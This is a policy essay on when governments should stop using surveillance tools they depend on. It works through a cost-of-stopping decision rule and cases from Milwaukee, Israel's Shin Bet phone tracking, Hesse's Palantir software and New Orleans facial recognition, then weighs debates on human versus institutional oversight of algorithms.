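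Agencies sometimes stop using a surveillance tool they consider useful, despite fear of blame. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) describes how Milwaukee's police stopped using the technology in February 2026 while insisting that it was useful for catching violent criminals. Their chief of staff wrote that public trust was far more valuable. The day before, the city's Fire and Police Commission had heard more than three hours of public testimony, and three commissioners had spoken openly about ordering a halt. The police also had little to dismantle, because they had no system of their own and had been asking other agencies to run their searches.

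### An illustrative decision rule

Suppose an agency could express everything in the same units, including the harm of a wrongful stop. It should stop using a system when

(monthly harm − monthly benefit) × months of further use > cost of stopping

In this invented example, a system does 120 units of harm and 100 units of good a month, and the agency expects to use it for another 24 months. Stopping now would avoid a net harm of 20 units a month, or 480 units in total. If retraining staff, rewriting procedures and leaving the contract would cost the equivalent of 200 units, the agency should stop, because it would be 280 units better off.

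In the next case, the cost of stopping grows by 10 a month as staff leave or forget the old way of working. The harm and benefit stay the same, and the agency always looks 24 months ahead.

| Months from now | Cost of stopping | Gain from stopping | Decision | Months of further use at which stopping breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 480 | Stop | 10 |
| 12 | 320 | 480 | Stop | 16 |
| 24 | 440 | 480 | Stop, narrowly | 22 |
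| 28 | 480 | 480 | Either | 24 |
| 36 | 560 | 480 | Keep | 28 |

After three years the same system stays on, although it has not improved and has done 720 units of net harm in that time.

The last column weakens the agency's excuse for keeping the system. Stopping causes disruption once, but the net harm of 20 recurs every month, so even after three years of use, an agency planning more than 28 months ahead should still stop. Dependence justifies keeping a harmful system only if the agency will soon replace it anyway. A mayor with two years left in office may decide differently, because the disruption would come during this term and much of the benefit in the next.

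The agency will also overstate the system's benefit if it compares the system with a fallback procedure that nobody has practised for three years. If it then adds the cost of restoring that fallback to the cost of stopping, it will count the effect of the same neglect twice.

An agency can pay to keep the cost of stopping down. Suppose it spends 3 a month, or 108 over three years, on outage rehearsals and manual practice, and this holds the cost of stopping at 200. If it then discovers that the system is doing net harm, it can stop and gain 280 instead of having to keep the system running. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that discovery is at least 108/280, or about 39%. The threshold is lower once the agency counts the value of the practice in ordinary outages.

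### Israel: a temporary tool without a replacement

In March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, to trace people who had been near COVID-19 patients. The Shin Bet used a phone tracking system built for counter-terrorism, which officials called "the Tool". The system looked for phones that had been within two metres of a patient's phone for more than 15 minutes, and the Health Ministry ordered their owners to quarantine.

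Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the tracking in April 2020, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020). Existing law could authorise it for a while, but the government needed new legislation to continue. Chief Justice Esther Hayut added that an authorisation could last only as long as there was no practical possibility of developing a suitable alternative, according to the Library of Congress (2020). This made dependence on the tracking a legal condition for continuing it, which gave the government a reason not to develop an alternative if it wanted to keep the tracking.

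The tracking stopped in June. The Shin Bet does not seem to have minded, since its head, Nadav Argaman, had reportedly told ministers that his service should not do a civilian job and suggested a phone app instead (Privacy International's *Israeli government panel blocks use of Shin Bet to track coronavirus patients*). Infections then rose again, and in early July the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted 51–38 to bring the tracking back (Israel Hayom, 2020). The government could authorise it for only up to three weeks at a time, but it renewed the authorisation almost automatically, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021).

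The Tool found many patients by flagging a very large number of contacts. The State Comptroller of Israel's audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, counted 499,577 flagged contacts of 43,250 patients by early August 2020. Of those contacts, 17,719 tested positive, or about 3.5%. When officials questioned patients, about 24% of the contacts they identified tested positive. This gap probably overstates how much more accurate questioning was, because patients readily name the people they live with, who are the most likely to catch the virus. After adjusting for family members and duplicates, the Health Ministry put the Tool's later rate at 7.3%. The audit also credited the Tool with locating almost 30% of all known patients.

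The 3.5% is not an accuracy rate, because a contact who tests negative may still have been a real contact. But the Tool did make mistakes. For example, it could not detect that two people were on different floors of a building. Officials who examined quarantine messages found about 40% unjustified. The Jerusalem Post reported that the ministry had released close to 12,000 people who appealed.

Knesset members argued that the Tool was holding back the civilian app meant to replace it. One of them, Avidar, accused the government of deliberately neglecting alternatives because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu preferred the Shin Bet. Officials replied that the app was nowhere near the 60% of the population it needed, and Avidar cited a study in which anything above 10% could make a large difference (The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset puts brakes on coronavirus emergency measures*). In one week that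 summer, 71,600 people downloaded the app and 74,000 removed it. Voluntary apps also struggled in other countries, so the Tool does not fully explain the app's low uptake.

Israel Hayom (2020) reported that in December 2020 ministers extended the tracking by 14 days instead of the usual 21, and ordered a review of whether to narrow it, because human contact tracing by the army's Home Front Command had improved. The law was due to expire in January 2021. But the Knesset had dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget, and a constitutional rule automatically extends laws that would expire around the time of a dissolution, so the law did not expire as its sunset clause required.

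On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court voted six to one to restrict the tracking. From 14 March, the Shin Bet could track only the contacts of patients who refused to cooperate with human tracers or to give details. Hayut faulted the government for renewing the power without considering the growth in human tracing, a possible civilian app or the vaccination campaign. Other judges criticised the Tool's inaccuracy and the lack of investment in alternatives. In its ruling, the court recalled an early fear that "the temporary may become permanent", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won’t cooperate*.

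The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, called the ruling a "crime against the health of Israeli citizens" and claimed that the tracking had saved more than 500,000 lives. He did not explain the figure. Israel had about 9 million people and had recorded 5,758 deaths, so he was claiming that without the Tool the virus would have killed another one in 18 people. His response is a clear example of the blame judges can face for ordering a system to stop.

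A Knesset committee also refused one government request to extend the tracking. Its chairman, Zvi Hauser, said the surveillance was by then making only a "minimum contribution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset denies gov't request to extend Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*. Earlier, while the tracking was off, he had promised to work for its return unless somebody found a civilian substitute by the end of the month (Israel National News). In terms of the decision rule, he was willing to stop once the monthly benefit had fallen.

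### Hesse: software that police already used

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave Hesse time to replace its defective law on Palantir's software largely because police there already used the software thousands of times a year. Frequent use is a poor measure of dependence. The software searches databases the police already have, so an investigator without it could still search them one by one and compare the results. That might add an hour to a burglary case and several days to an inquiry into a terrorist network, where the delay could matter a great deal. A court could judge dependence better by sampling past searches and asking how long each would have taken by hand.

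Relying on software that searches across police databases is different from relying on Palantir to supply it. If Hesse changed supplier, it would keep its records but would have to rebuild the connections between databases and retrain its officers. If it stopped using such software altogether, it would also need more investigators. The number of searches does not show how much either change would cost.

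The court's interim conditions did not require police to prepare to work without the software. If the court also finds fault with Hesse's replacement law, it will have to weigh the same disruption again, after police have used the software for several more years.

### New Orleans: a pause that outlasted a jailbreak

In New Orleans, a dramatic crime followed soon after a halt to live facial recognition alerts. Police had used Project NOLA's live facial recognition in dozens of arrests since 2023, Lartey reports. A police captain realised the alerts might be a problem, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. In early April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused them while she checked whether they broke the city's ordinance.

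On 16 May, ten inmates escaped from the city jail. Kirkpatrick said facial recognition had identified one of them that day and this was "the exact reason" the technology was so critical (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Within weeks, two council members were sponsoring a looser ordinance at the police's request. One of them, Oliver Thomas, said the tool could have helped recognise the escapees quickly. The other, Eugene Green, wanted police to be able to use it in emergencies without all the existing safeguards. A coalition of more than 600 businesses and nonprofits joined the campaign.

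The escape was weaker evidence against the pause than it seemed. The pause stopped only Project NOLA's direct alerts to city officers. The cameras kept running, and one alert helped the Louisiana State Police catch the first escapee. To show that the pause did any harm, its critics would have needed to point to a sighting that city officers could have acted on sooner than the state police did.

The department also showed little sign of relying on the searches it was allowed to make. Under the ordinance, officers could ask state analysts to run a photograph from certain violent crimes. They did so 19 times in 2023 and got one useful match. The permitted procedure may have been too slow to be worth using, as supporters of live alerts argued, or officers may usually have been able to do without it.

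The alerts stayed off, and Kirkpatrick, who wanted live facial recognition, refused to turn them back on until she was sure they were legal. The council postponed the new ordinance several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August. His campaign said the ordinance needed further study, including a review of a new state law on immigration enforcement. Kirkpatrick's other idea, a city-owned network, stalled because opponents feared federal or state agencies would take control of it.

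The pause held partly because it stopped so little. Lagarde said in December that Project NOLA still sent "unsolicited" tips to the city police, since it kept track of whom they were looking for. It also still worked for state and federal agencies. The American Civil Liberties Union's report of continued police use in April 2026 suggests the pause may not have been complete. Such a pause is easy to maintain because the police keep much of the benefit, but people on the street still face much of the risk.

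The city's politicians responded faster to the escape than to a false match a year later. In 2026 a casino's facial recognition wrongly linked a community worker to a crime, and the casino passed the information to the police. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), he describes writing letters, hiring a lawyer and spending three months asking for an apology. The mayor's administration did not reply. The council gave him a proclamation for his 16 years of community work, but moved the presentation out of the public meeting. This is one person's account and Project NOLA was not involved, but it fits the idea that politicians expect more blame when a suspect is missed than when someone is wrongly accused.

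### The case against relying on human review

Governments that worry about these systems usually require a person to check the output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal scholar Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that they protect the software more than the public. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about one prediction at the moment the software makes it, as when an officer decides whether to override an alert. His criticism does not cover a council's power to shut a system down.

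Ben Green cites evidence that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. He argues that a law allowing a risky tool on condition that a person has the final say therefore removes little of the risk but makes the tool look acceptable. Legislators can then approve software they might otherwise have refused, and when it goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

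New York police policy requires a supervisor to approve facial recognition candidates before investigators receive them. A city watchdog found that about 33% of the Intelligence Division's recorded searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The watchdog conceded that the written rule was ambiguous. It also found 98 approved requests for searches by a federal agency and no record of a refusal. Every request may have deserved approval, but the records gave little explanation of why they were approved.

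The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what law a legislature would have passed without an oversight rule. The claim that reviewers fail also needs qualifying. Officers in the London trials caught only about half of the known false alerts, but without their review, police might have tried to stop everyone the software flagged. Green accepts that governments should not simply drop human review and let the software decide.

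He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human review it plans works. It could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, no matter who checks the results. The agency would then have to publish its justification and win approval through a public, democratic process before adopting the tool.

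San Diego's surveillance ordinance came fairly close to that last step, but the council overruled its advisory board. Elected politicians can be as careless as the officials who check alerts, so Green's proposal depends on refusing any application that lacks the evidence.

### Better reviewers or automatic halts

Johann Laux, who leads a project on the law of human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, wants to find out how to make human review work. He describes, in the institute's February 2026 podcast episode *The Human Interface*, an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box. To know whether the instructions work, the employer would have to test what the overseer does with them. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way before anyone trusts it, though he admits this would be slow and expensive.

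Laux shares much of Green's diagnosis. Studies find that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, and Laux points out that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He also borrows Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to the machine takes the blame when it fails. The two differ mainly over the remedy, with Green putting the burden on the agency before it adopts a system and Laux concentrating on training and testing the person who checks it. An agency could do both, since Green also asks for evidence that the checking works.

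Others consider case-by-case review the wrong tool. *The red flag for AI?*, a 2026 essay by Palmer, a cyber security official, compares it to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer argues that the main danger of AI is the same error repeated many times, and that a person checking each decision controls this danger less well than testing before deployment, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system. He makes an exception for a small class of decisions that seriously affect somebody, where a person should hear the case and be able to change the outcome.

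Most alerts in this field fall within that exception, since they can end in an arrest or a lost benefit. Automatic halts also require information the software lacks. It can detect that a camera has stopped sending data or that alerts have doubled overnight, but it has no record that a face match was wrong until an officer checks the match and enters the result.

### If the agency cannot work without the tool

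Dependence weakens automatic halts the most. San Diego's council postponed its own shutdown deadline in 2023 because essential services were at risk. A manager whose border crossing closes whenever the error rate passes 5% will be under similar pressure to raise the limit to 10%. An automatic halt is more likely to stay in place if it stops something small, such as alerts from one faulty camera or one outdated watchlist, while everything else keeps running.

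Green's warning becomes more serious as an agency grows dependent on a tool. If an officer's approval makes a flawed tool look acceptable for five years, the agency can lose its alternatives in that time. His remedy also weakens over the same period, because a council can easily refuse a tool that nobody uses yet, but refusing it later means shutting it down. To address this, the written justification could explain how the agency would work without the tool and include results from a rehearsal. The approval could expire unless the agency repeats the rehearsal.

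An agency can do Laux's tests however much it relies on its system, because they take place while the system is running. The tests can lead to better training and fewer wrongful stops. But if they show that reviewers hardly ever catch an error, an agency that cannot shut the system down has no good response. It can add a second reviewer or raise the score needed for an alert, and accept that it will miss more people.

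Dependence on a surveillance system weakens the power to override a single alert less than it weakens other forms of human control. An officer can reject one doubtful face match, and spare someone a wrongful stop, even in a police force that could not function without facial recognition. This is a good reason to keep human review and to give reviewers more time and better evidence. But overriding single alerts does not fix an error that affects thousands of people in the same way, because each reviewer sees only a few of the cases and may take each for an isolated mistake.

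A court or council facing such an error can still narrow the system's use, as Israel's judges did in 2021. They kept phone tracking for patients who would not talk to a human tracer and ended it for everyone else. They could do this because the state had by then expanded human contact tracing.
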